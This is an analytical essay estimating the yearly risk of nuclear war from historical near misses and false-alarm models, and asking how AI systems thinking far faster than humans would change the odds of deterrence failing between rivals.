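If several near misses have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of becoming a large war, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them would have done so is

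1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The table applies this to the four incidents between Washington and Moscow. For B-59, it multiplies the chance that the torpedo is fired by the chance that a large war follows. Hellman's earlier work used 10 to 50 percent for the second chance. The other percentages are assumptions, chosen to show how much the estimates of a sceptic and an alarmed reader of the same history could differ.

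| Near miss | Sceptical | Middle | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | 2% × 10% = 0.2% | 10% × 30% = 3% | 25% × 50% = 12.5% |
| NORAD, 1979 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Petrov, 1983 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| At least one large war | 0.23% | 3.9% | 19% |
| Yearly rate over 71 years | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

The highest yearly rate is about ninety times the lowest, although all three columns are based on the same events. B-59 contributes most of the risk in each column, so the estimates depend heavily on which submariner remembered that night correctly.

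Even the alarmed column reaches only 0.3 percent a year, so these four incidents alone cannot support an estimate of 1 percent. But Baum and colleagues compiled a dataset of 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. They assigned no probabilities, because experts disagree so much about how close the events came. If 50 lesser incidents each had a 0.1 percent chance of turning into nuclear war, together they would add about 5 percent, more than the middle column's total for the four famous ones.

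Just counting near misses doesn't improve the estimate of annual risk much. Suppose there were five serious ones in 71 years, and none led to war. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next one ends in war is 1/(5 + 2), or 14 percent. At five near misses every 71 years, the risk is then 1.0 percent a year. If there were fifty, the chance for each would fall to 1.9 percent, but they would happen ten times as often, so the risk would be 1.4 percent a year. Both results are close to the 1.4 percent that the same prior gives from the 71 years without war alone. Near misses can improve on that estimate only if we have some way to tell how close each one came to war.

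### Hidden fragility or working safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to fear that near misses come close to disaster. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity and can fail in its own way. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more dangerous incidents than the official safety record suggested.

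Two false alarms in June 1980 fit Perrow's description closely. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits were working. A 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 at random. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what happened next from declassified documents. Within about two minutes, Strategic Air Command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported a minute later that its sensors showed nothing, but the incident went on for 33 minutes. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Officers then raised the alert level, although an official inquiry found that every command post already believed the data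 were false. A command aircraft in the Pacific also took off. Engineers later put the computers back into the same configuration to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the false missiles reappeared, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again.

A feature meant to check the system caused the alarm, and people who knew the alarm was false kept following their checklists. But some facts support the other reading. The officers had direct data from satellites and radars, and the alert never reached the stage that would have involved the president. Afterwards, NORAD changed the message format and switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

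Some people see working safeguards in this record. Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan in print, argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero. Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war, whereas Lewis and colleagues concluded in 2014 that many incidents had.

The way each event was stopped gives some evidence about which side is right. In 1979 the satellites worked as designed, which counts in favor of the safeguards. On B-59, if Ketov is right, a stairway that happened to be blocked gave Arkhipov the time he needed. The number of remaining barriers also matters. Petrov's superiors could still have caught the error if he had missed it, whereas a torpedo officer who received Savitsky's order might have been the last barrier.

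A complete count of incidents, sorted by how far each one went, would be more informative than any single case. If safeguards failed independently and each caught nine events in ten, then for every 100 events that got past the first safeguard, about 10 would get past the second and 1 would get past the third. Counts of 100, 60 and 50 would instead mean that whatever defeated one safeguard usually defeated the next too, as Perrow would expect. No government has published such a count. NORAD did not record its occasional random computer failures until June 1980, and the Soviet record is even thinner.

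A falling rate of serious incidents after repairs would also suggest that the safeguards work. NORAD's record is poor evidence of such a fall, since its errors in 1980 came seven months after the false alarm caused by a test scenario in 1979 and had a different cause. The present evidence favours Sagan and Perrow's view that alarms and mistakes will keep occurring, but it also favours their critics' view that several of the most famous incidents, including Petrov's, were further from war than popular accounts suggest.

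### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A more basic objection to learning from near misses is that if one had ended in a war that killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. People may therefore see a reassuring history no matter how dangerous the world is. Interviewing only hundred-year-olds about their diet would mislead in the same way, because it would leave out anyone whose diet had killed them earlier.

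Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned this worry into a formula. Let P be the chance that some catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P at 50 percent and Q at 10 percent, this comes to 1/11, or about 9 percent. The true chance is 5.5 times the one survivors would infer from their past. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events that would certainly kill everyone.

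Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record needs no such correction. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations of volcanic eruptions, none of them fatal to humanity, and Jill, who has watched the same history from Mars. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so she can estimate the chance of an eruption from past frequency without correcting for her own survival. Jack has the same evidence about eruptions, so he should reach the same estimate, even though he could not have lived to see a record that included a fatal eruption.

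On this view, Jack needs to know how likely a true chance of 50 percent is, given what he has seen. The factor of 5.5 only describes what survivors would see if the true chance were 50 percent. Suppose he finds one eruption in 11 periods and that humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. The probability of that record is 11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × Q. It is about 72 times as high if P is 1/11 as if P is 1/2, and Q cancels out of the comparison. A world with an even chance of a deadly eruption in every period would hardly ever last long enough to produce Jack's record.

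A small exception may remain. In the forum discussion *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), which shares its title with Thomas's paper, Trammell imagines a world equally likely to face a 50 percent or a 10 percent risk of extinction at the end of its first period. Surviving that period lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 36 percent, as it would for any other event that failed to happen. Finnveden replies that the answer is 39 percent if there are two planets and one uses a particular theory that treats each person as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Finnveden finds that theory unreasonable and doubts that any sizeable anthropic shadow exists.

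Thomas has the stronger argument, and for nuclear war the correction would be small even if Ćirković and colleagues were right. Their paper deals mainly with natural disasters. In their formula, the true risk is at most 1/Q times the risk estimated from the historical record, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the disaster. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving a nuclear war between the superpowers, the true risk would be at most 11 percent higher than the estimate, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

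Thomas's reply leaves two difficulties. Jack knows how deadly an eruption is, but nobody knows how likely a near miss is to become a war. Surviving five near misses shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of war in each was no higher than 45 percent. The record also leaves out some near misses because governments keep secrets. The Soviet commanders omitted the B-59 incident from the report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962, and the press did not report it until 1995. Dramatic retelling may also make the known near misses look closer to war than they were.

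### What would stop a war between AI systems

Having time to deliberate did much to prevent war in 1962. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion, and an alternative version of his televised speech announced that the strikes had taken place. According to Hellman, Kennedy kept the crisis secret for a week by pressing newspapers to hold their stories. During that week several of the group, including the president, came to see the danger and chose a blockade. An AI system with a speed factor of 1,000 could do a week's thinking in ten minutes, so it might deliberate more than Kennedy could, but it would still have to wait for outside evidence. In the 1979 false alarm, satellite data took six minutes to settle whether an attack was under way, and faster thinking would not have brought the data any sooner.

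Kennedy also hesitated to follow his own plan. He and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down an American U-2 spy plane, but when a Soviet missile brought one down over Cuba on 27 October, killing its pilot, he held back, which infuriated the military. An AI system could keep the same freedom to reconsider, but it might give that freedom up on purpose, because a rival is more likely to believe a threat of retaliation that nobody can call off. On the other hand, an AI system has no eyes that a searchlight could dazzle, and it need not panic as Savitsky did.

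Disobedience may be the hardest of these protections to reproduce. The British general at Pristina refused an order partly because he and the person who gave it had different views of the risk. An AI system might give control of its weapons to copies of itself. If two independent officers must both agree to launch, and each has a 10 percent chance of being fooled by a false alarm, both will be fooled 1 percent of the time. Two copies that always reason alike from the same data would both be fooled 10 percent of the time.

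Arkhipov's example suggests a partial replacement. According to Ketov, Arkhipov calmed the captain because he was still on the tower and could see what the Americans were doing. Copies of one system could likewise check each other if they drew on separate sensors, and a system built or trained differently would be a stronger check. But the officers of June 1980 also had separate sensors, and they still gave weight to a display of random numbers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* attributes this largely to procedures built on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. If rival AI systems expect a surprise attack, every copy and every check could share the same assumption.

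Each extra check can also block a justified retaliation. If two independent checkers must both approve a launch, and each wrongly blocks 10 percent of justified retaliations, justified retaliation goes ahead only 81 percent of the time. A rival that knew this would have less to fear from striking first.

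## Converting human years into AI time

The range of 0.05 to 2 percent a year comes from rivals whose leaders thought at human speed. Applying it to AI systems requires knowing which parts of the risk depend on calendar time and which depend on the number of decisions made. The nuclear record doesn't show this, because human governments make roughly the same number of decisions each year. If AI systems make more decisions per year, only the parts that depend on the number of decisions would raise the annual risk.

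AI agents already provide a small example. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examined how often agents completed 170 software and reasoning tasks of very different lengths. A constant failure rate fitted the results about as well as a more complicated curve when tasks were measured by how long a person would need, not how long the agent took. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person 59 minutes, so a constant failure rate implies 25 percent on tasks twice as long. If the same agent ran ten times as fast and made the same mistakes, it would still fail half of the 59-minute tasks, but it would reach those failures in a tenth of the time.

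### What each risk depends on

Some of the risk in a standoff depends on calendar time. The faulty chip that put false missiles on American displays in June 1980 would have failed just as often with an AI system reading the displays. The risk from ageing hardware also depends on calendar time, as does the risk while one side builds or moves weapons.

The risk from errors of judgement depends on how many decisions a system makes. Each time it judges whether its rival is about to attack, or how far it can push a threat, it has some chance of making a disastrous mistake. If it makes a hundred times as many such judgements in a year, and each is as risky as before, it runs a hundred times the risk.

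Crises depend on how many exchanges the rivals have, and an exchange is partly thinking and partly waiting for something to happen in the world. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction f of each exchange at human speed. With a speed factor of k, the exchange takes f/k + (1 − f) of the time it used to. If f is 0.9 and k is 100, that comes to 10.9 percent, so the rivals can fit in about nine times as many exchanges. They could never fit in more than ten times as many, however fast they thought. (Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.) Part of the risk from crises therefore belongs with the decisions and part with the calendar, which leaves two terms:

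yearly rate = calendar part + k × decision part

The median time to failure, by which deterrence is as likely as not to have failed, is about 0.69 divided by the total yearly failure rate. The table shows how the median changes with speed, assuming a total rate of 1 percent a year at human speed.

| Share of the risk that scales with k | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
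| All | 69 years | 6.9 years | 8 months | 25 days |
| Half | 69 years | 13 years | 16 months | 51 days |
| A quarter | 69 years | 21 years | 2.7 years | 3.3 months |
| One hundredth | 69 years | 64 years | 35 years | 6.3 years |
| None | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |

If half of the risk depends on calendar time, the median time until deterrence fails at high speeds is only about twice what it would be if all of the risk scaled with thinking speed. At k = 100, the median stays close to its human length only if nearly all of the risk depends on calendar time. If even a hundredth of the risk scales with thinking speed, the median falls by about half.

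The Cold War gives a rough idea of the share. In Lundgren's estimate, mishaps carried about three-quarters of the combined risk from mishaps and crises. If the risk from mishaps depends only on calendar time and the risk from crises scales fully with thinking speed, the "quarter" row applies. Without the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the two estimated risks are about equal, and the "half" row applies. Both rows probably overstate the risk from crises, since full scaling assumes that nobody ever has to wait for anything. They may understate the risk from mishaps, because someone still has to judge each alarm, and speed could change the chance of judging it wrongly.

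### How fast AI systems work

Nobody has measured k for the decisions that matter in a standoff. The nearest measurements concern office and technical work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed people and agents on the same tasks. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, and used 96.4 percent fewer actions. These averages imply that agents took about a third as many actions per minute as people, so counting actions would put k below 1. The value of k therefore depends on what counts as a decision, since one script can replace a long series of clicks.

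Text output gives much higher figures. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark produces more than 1,200 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, and at three-quarters of a word each, that is about 360 times the pace of ordinary speech. Willison also describes a chip from the startup Taalas that runs a small 2024 model at 17,000 tokens a second, or about 5,000 times the pace. But people think much more than they say. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an older essay, estimates that a computer with the brain's capacity could run the language models of its day at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. On that view, a model writes quickly because each token takes very little computation compared with what a brain does, not because it thinks faster. The essayist Gwern replies, in effect,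 that this is true of today's machines but need not be true of later ones, since circuits switch far faster than neurons and no law of nature limits a human-level AI to human speed.

Running many copies also differs from thinking fast. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts running time and does not show that research is going three times as fast. In a standoff, a thousand copies working at human speed make a thousand times as many decisions as one copy, and any of those decisions could be a fatal error. However, the extra copies do not shorten an exchange in which each move has to wait for the one before.

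People slow the work down too. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional tasks, estimates the time saved when an expert reviews each output, asks for another if it is poor, and does the job alone if necessary. An AI system whose makers insist on approving its important decisions would likewise be able to act on them only as fast as its makers approved them.

A k of 10 therefore fairly describes agents on some whole tasks in 2025, while values of 100 and 1,000 are assumptions about later systems.

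Even a true k of 1,000 would not produce a thousand crises for every human one, because rivals need something physical or political to quarrel about. Two of Hellman's three possible triggers for a crisis over Cuba involved putting missiles or missile defences in other countries. The Kashmir crisis of 2025 began with a shooting. Crises also take up very little time. The Cuban crisis lasted about two weeks, and it was the only major one that Hellman counted in 50 years. Faster thinking might have shortened those two weeks to an afternoon, but it would have done little to shorten the decades before and after them.

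Weapons also take years to build and modify. Work on the first of the American Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). Carrying out an attack is also slower than planning one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that an attacker that has located every mobile missile launcher must still pass the locations to its forces and launch, and by then the launchers will have moved.

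Slow construction does not always make a standoff safer. Generous and colleagues write that defence planning relies on the pace of building defences staying in step with the pace of the science that might defeat them, and that AI will break this link. At k = 100, the eleven years it takes to build a submarine would give a rival 1,100 subjective years to look for a way to find it. If software alone can exploit the weakness, the attacker has nothing to build, so the risk grows with k even though the submarine is still built in calendar time.

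AI rivals might also clash over things that change at machine speed, such as access to computers or intrusions into each other's networks. Financial markets have operated at close to that speed for about twenty years.

### What happened when markets sped up

On 6 May 2010, when traders in American markets were already nervous, a mutual fund group set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. So when other traders reacted by trading more, it sold faster. In thirteen minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy fell to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

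At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each day. Prices then steadied and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one event cannot prove that the pause worked, but the timing is consistent with its claim. The pause seems to have stopped the spiral even though the program that started it kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

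It covered only one product on one exchange. Elsewhere, individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in Euromoney's *FX comment*, said differing rules across exchanges had worsened the disruption.

The crash began when a person decided to sell 75,000 contracts and a badly designed program carried out the sale in a market with too few buyers. High-frequency traders did not start it. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account and found that these traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb the sale.

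Smaller crashes are far more common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 percent that took less than 1.5 seconds and had at least ten steps in one direction. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. By comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), describes an abrupt change in behaviour at speeds too fast for people to step in.

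Johnson and colleagues attribute the change to crowding. In their model, N traders watch the last m price movements and choose among 2ᵐ⁺¹ strategies. An algorithm that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so m is small and there are fewer strategies than traders. Many traders then use the same strategy and move together, and price swings grow in proportion to N instead of its square root. If this is right, the extra danger comes from fast systems being alike. Two AI rivals that each run many copies of one model would each have the same problem among their own copies.

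Later data point to thin trading instead. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 such events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events came from American Airlines shares on a single day. The events clustered when few orders were waiting, especially just after the main session opened and closed. Often a single jump in the quoted price made up most of the move. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that thin trading is the likely cause and that it hardly matters whether a human or a machine places the order. If so, the number of events depends on how often the market is thin, and faster reactions add little.

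Sometimes nobody can tell what caused a sudden failure. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that an official study found no clear single cause for a brief crash in US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014. Rivals who came close to war within a few seconds might have just as much trouble finding out why, and then they could not fix the fault.

Markets differ from a standoff between AI systems in several ways. Most share prices had recovered within half an hour of the 2010 crash, and exchanges can cancel plainly mistaken trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone. The exchange could also stop all trading in the contract at once, while no comparable authority could stop two AI rivals. Trading also requires no physical movement, so markets show how machines interact at speed without physical delays. Even so, the six years of data contain 18,520 small events and only one crash that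 spread through the whole system. This is mildly reassuring about how often small, fast events grow into large ones, though nothing suggests that the ratio would be the same for weapons.

### Whether faster systems can check their way out

The main objection to multiplying by k is that a fast system can also think longer about each decision. How much better would its decisions have to be? Let n be the number of decisions in a subjective year and e the chance that any one of them leads to war. The decision part of the yearly rate is n × e at human speed and k × n × e at speed k. To hold it constant, the system must bring the chance of error down to

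e/k per decision.

If one human decision in a million would have started a war, a system with k = 100 can afford one in 100 million.

A few independent checks per decision would be enough to offset the risk of making more decisions. Suppose a system thinks 300 times as fast as a person and uses this speed to make 100 times as many decisions, checking each one twice. If each check misses a tenth of the errors, the two together miss a hundredth, and the risk from decisions stays at the human level. At 400 times human speed, the system would have time for a third check, and that risk would fall to a tenth of the human level. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of k, so speed is an advantage on these assumptions.

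But a system's checks may share the same blind spots, just as two copies that reason alike may. Suppose 5 percent of its errors come from a false belief that rechecking never reveals. Two checks then leave 6 percent of the errors instead of 1 percent, and at k = 100 the decision part is six times the human level. Unlimited checking would still leave it at five times the human level.

Tests of AI agents suggest that blind spots of this kind are common. When agents attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent (figures calculated by Nguyen and Fithian and reported in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). Extra time does not obviously help either. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing microscope images and similar pictures, the longest third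 of runs on a task scored about the same as the shortest third, and the worst runs took a median of 21 minutes, against 10 for the good ones. These results are not conclusive, because a second attempt is not the same as a check designed to find mistakes, and an agent may take longer because it is already stuck.

The same correlation weakens the case for multiplying by k. A system that decides every second whether to attack, with no new information, will mostly reach the same decision each time. If it decides not to attack, later repetitions add hardly any risk. Only decisions that carry a new chance of error belong in the count, and these may occur at the pace of outside events.

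It is also uncertain whether the chance of error stays the same over a long run of decisions. Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the usual success curves cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. In Zhao's four experiments, asking two models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were identical in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to cause the largest part of the effect. In a standoff, a system with more to keep track of might therefore make worse decisions from the start.

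Agents' error rates are falling fast in calendar terms. In METR's data, the length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every seven months. In Ord's model, this means the failure rate per human-minute halved over the same period. OpenAI's more recent figures show a similar pace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, it nearly halved in those seven months. At this pace, a hundredfold improvement would take between six and seven halvings, or about four years, and a thousandfold improvement would take just under six years.

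The errors could fall by a factor of 100, but the systems would also be getting faster, and the net effect depends on which changes more. The improvement also has to start from human reliability, and in *Buildrix* (2026), a pilot with eight building-engineering tasks, agents scored 78 on average and engineers 84. If AI systems matched human reliability but worked ten times as fast, the part of the risk that comes from decisions would be ten times as high. More careful decisions would not reduce the part that depends on calendar time.

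### Slowing down on purpose

Rivals could agree to act slowly. If two systems with k = 100 made dangerous moves no more often than human governments do, the median time to failure in the table would rise from months back to 69 years. The systems could still think at full speed between moves. For a system with k = 1,000, even a five-second pause like the one in Chicago would allow as much thinking as a human could do in 83 minutes.

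But each side would gain by cheating. A system with k = 100 that kept preparing an attack through a one-day pause would get a hundred days of planning while its rival did none. Markets show how strong the incentive to be faster can be, even when the gain is small. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable that would save traders 5 milliseconds, and a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. Traders benefit from being faster than their competitors. Kirilenko and colleagues found that prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought, which fits the theory that these traders accept offers that slower traders have not had time to withdraw. A trader who slowed down alone would leave outdated offers for faster traders to accept.

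Armed forces are also under pressure to act faster. Horowitz describes how they want to operate at "machine speed" so that they can decide and act before an opponent does, and how fear of losing quickly could push states to launch on warning or to give subordinates launch authority in advance. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. This commitment deliberately limits k, but it holds only as long as leaders believe they can accept slower decisions. Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with automation. He also suggests an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which rivals would share information about what they deploy.

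An agreement to think slowly would be very hard to verify, since the thinking takes place inside data centres. An agreement to act slowly is easier to check if the delay is physical. For instance, two sides could store their warheads away from their missiles, so that any attack would need hours of visible work. But a side that secretly kept a few missiles ready would then have a larger advantage than before, and the same delay would slow retaliation. A hidden submarine avoids this problem because it still deters even if it retaliates a week late, so its owner gives up little by acting at human speed.

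## How false alarms start a war, and how speed changes the odds

A side that could lose its weapons in a first strike may be unable to retaliate if it waits. When its sensors indicate an attack, it has to find out whether the attack is real while it can still respond. The decision time is the time between a sign of attack and the last moment for a planned response. Barrett and colleagues modelled how a false alarm could remain unresolved beyond the decision time, pass every check and lead American or Russian leaders to launch.

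### From a sensor signal to a launch

The American warning procedure in the model dates from about 1975. When one sensor system, such as a satellite, detects a possible missile, NORAD calls a missile display conference and its operators investigate. If a second kind of sensor, usually ground radar, also detects it, NORAD calls a threat assessment conference. If NORAD is then highly confident that the attack is real, it calls a missile attack conference to brief the president and the secretary of defense, who decide whether to launch.

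Most alarms go no further than a display conference. NORAD held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983, or 999 in all. Over the same seven years it held six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. Six cases are too few to show how reliably a threat assessment conference stops a false alarm, since no failures in six is consistent with any failure rate up to about 39 percent. Barrett and colleagues know of only one alarm that reached the equivalent of a missile attack conference in the United States or Russia, which was set off by a Norwegian rocket in 1995.

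They arrange these steps in a fault tree, a diagram with the war at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. Where any one of several events would be enough, they join the events with OR and add their yearly rates. Where several events must all happen, they join them with AND and multiply the rate of the starting event by the chance of each later step.

In calm times, for example, a war needs a threat assessment conference, a promotion to a missile attack conference and a decision to launch. NORAD's six threat assessment conferences come to 0.86 a year. Barrett and colleagues treat the Russian system as equivalent to the American one, so the two countries together have about 1.7 a year. Suppose that one in 50 leads to a missile attack conference. For the launch decision, the model starts from a uniform prior and adds one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket, in which nobody launched.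 That makes the average chance of a launch 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. The yearly rate is then

1.7 × 1/50 × 1/3 = 0.011, or about 1.1 percent.

A crisis adds another branch to the tree because it lowers the standard of evidence. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence (the general view of how likely an attack was), and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already points towards an attack, so a single sensor can be enough. Even a sensor that stops working could count as a sign of attack, since the enemy might have sabotaged it. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat any display conference that operators don't resolve in time during a crisis as a serious warning. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, the two countries would hold about 16 display conferences in three weeks.

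It can be reasonable to take alarms more seriously in a crisis. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives 100 false alarms a year, or about a 1 in 526 chance of one in any ten-minute period. If the chance of an attack in those ten minutes is one in a million, an alarm raises it to only 0.05 percent. At the worst point of a crisis, when the chance might be one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about 34 percent. An AI system that applied Bayes's theorem perfectly would reach the same estimates.

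### What the model gives, and how far to trust it

Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a crisis between 0 and 6 percent. The most likely value is 2 percent, which is Hellman's count of one crisis in 50 years. In their model, a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Where they had no data, they allowed the full range of possibilities, so the chance that leaders in a crisis would launch on a false warning could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. They then used a computer to draw 10,000 combinations of inputs and calculate the yearly risk of war for each.

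The mean risk is 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. About half of the mean risk therefore comes from crises, though the two countries are in crisis only slightly more than a thousandth of the time. On these assumptions, a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day.

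A median of 0.9 percent for false alarms alone is nearly as high as Hellman's figure for all causes of nuclear war combined. It is probably too high, mainly because of the last step. A uniform prior implies that leaders would launch on half of the false attack warnings that reach them in a crisis and a third of those that reach them in calm times, and nothing in the record supports fractions that large. If leaders in calm times launched on one false warning in a hundred, the 1.1 percent in the example above would fall to 0.03 percent.

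Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that inputs of this kind push the estimate up, but they also list reasons it could be too low, chiefly that the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail. They treat separate alarms as independent and use alarm counts that were three decades old at the time. NORAD has published no counts since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to particular values than to the ranges and overall trends.

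Halving the number of false alarms lowers the modelled risk by less than half, because each threat assessment conference that ends without a promotion is evidence that the next one will too, and fewer alarms provide less of this evidence. Two new AI rivals would have no such record, so an outsider would have even less basis for judging how they would respond.

Much of the model comes from two studies from the 1980s. Six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980 prompted Marsh's master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985). Marsh worked out the steps in the missile warning system and the time each one left for a decision. In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about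 half of all lengthy crises. They didn't estimate how often such crises happen, and Barrett and colleagues added that step.

### The check and the deadline

Speed enters the model through one formula. Let the checking time be the average time needed to find out that an alarm is false. If operators are equally likely to settle the matter in each minute that they spend on it, then

chance that an alarm is unresolved at the deadline = exp(−decision time / checking time).

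With 10 minutes to decide and an average of 2 minutes to check an alarm, the chance that the check doesn't finish in time is exp(−5), or 0.67 percent. The effect of a tenfold speedup depends heavily on which part of the process gets faster.

| | Decision time | Checking time | Chance that an alarm is unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.67% |
| Checking ten times faster | 10 minutes | 12 seconds | practically zero (2 × 10⁻²²) |
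| Checking and attack both ten times faster | 1 minute | 12 seconds | 0.67% |

The risk from each alarm depends only on how long checking takes relative to the deadline. Faster checking nearly removes that risk if the deadline stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if the deadline shrinks by the same factor.

An unresolved alarm does not always start a war, since leaders may still choose to ride out the apparent attack. But a crisis contains many alarms. If there are 16, and each has a 0.67 percent chance of outlasting its deadline, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent.

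The decision times Barrett and colleagues use depend heavily on the type of weapon. The table uses their most likely values for a crisis, when data from one kind of sensor is enough to act on, and their most likely checking time of 3.5 minutes.

| Apparent attack | Decision time | Chance that the alarm is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles aimed at the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
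| Land-based missiles aimed at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles aimed at the United States | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles aimed at Russia | almost none | almost 100% |

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would arrive so quickly that even very good operators could rarely determine in time whether an alarm was false. Nearly all of the danger from unresolved alarms comes from these short warnings.

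The assumption behind the formula is convenient, but Barrett and colleagues say it needs checking against data. It probably understates the risk, because some alarms are much harder to resolve than others. Suppose that 1 percent of alarms take an average of 20 minutes to check instead of 2. The chance that a random alarm is unresolved after 10 minutes nearly doubles, from 0.67 to 1.3 percent, and the harder alarms make up about half of those still unresolved.

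### Slow weapons and fast ones

If AI rivals threaten each other with missiles or drones, faster thinking helps because they can do more checking before the weapons arrive. An intercontinental missile leaves up to half an hour for a decision, however fast the systems think. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could speed up the checking. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software to assess from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the known signatures of missiles, or detect signs that a sensor is broken. The last of these would have been useful in June 1980, when a faulty chip caused false warnings of incoming missiles.

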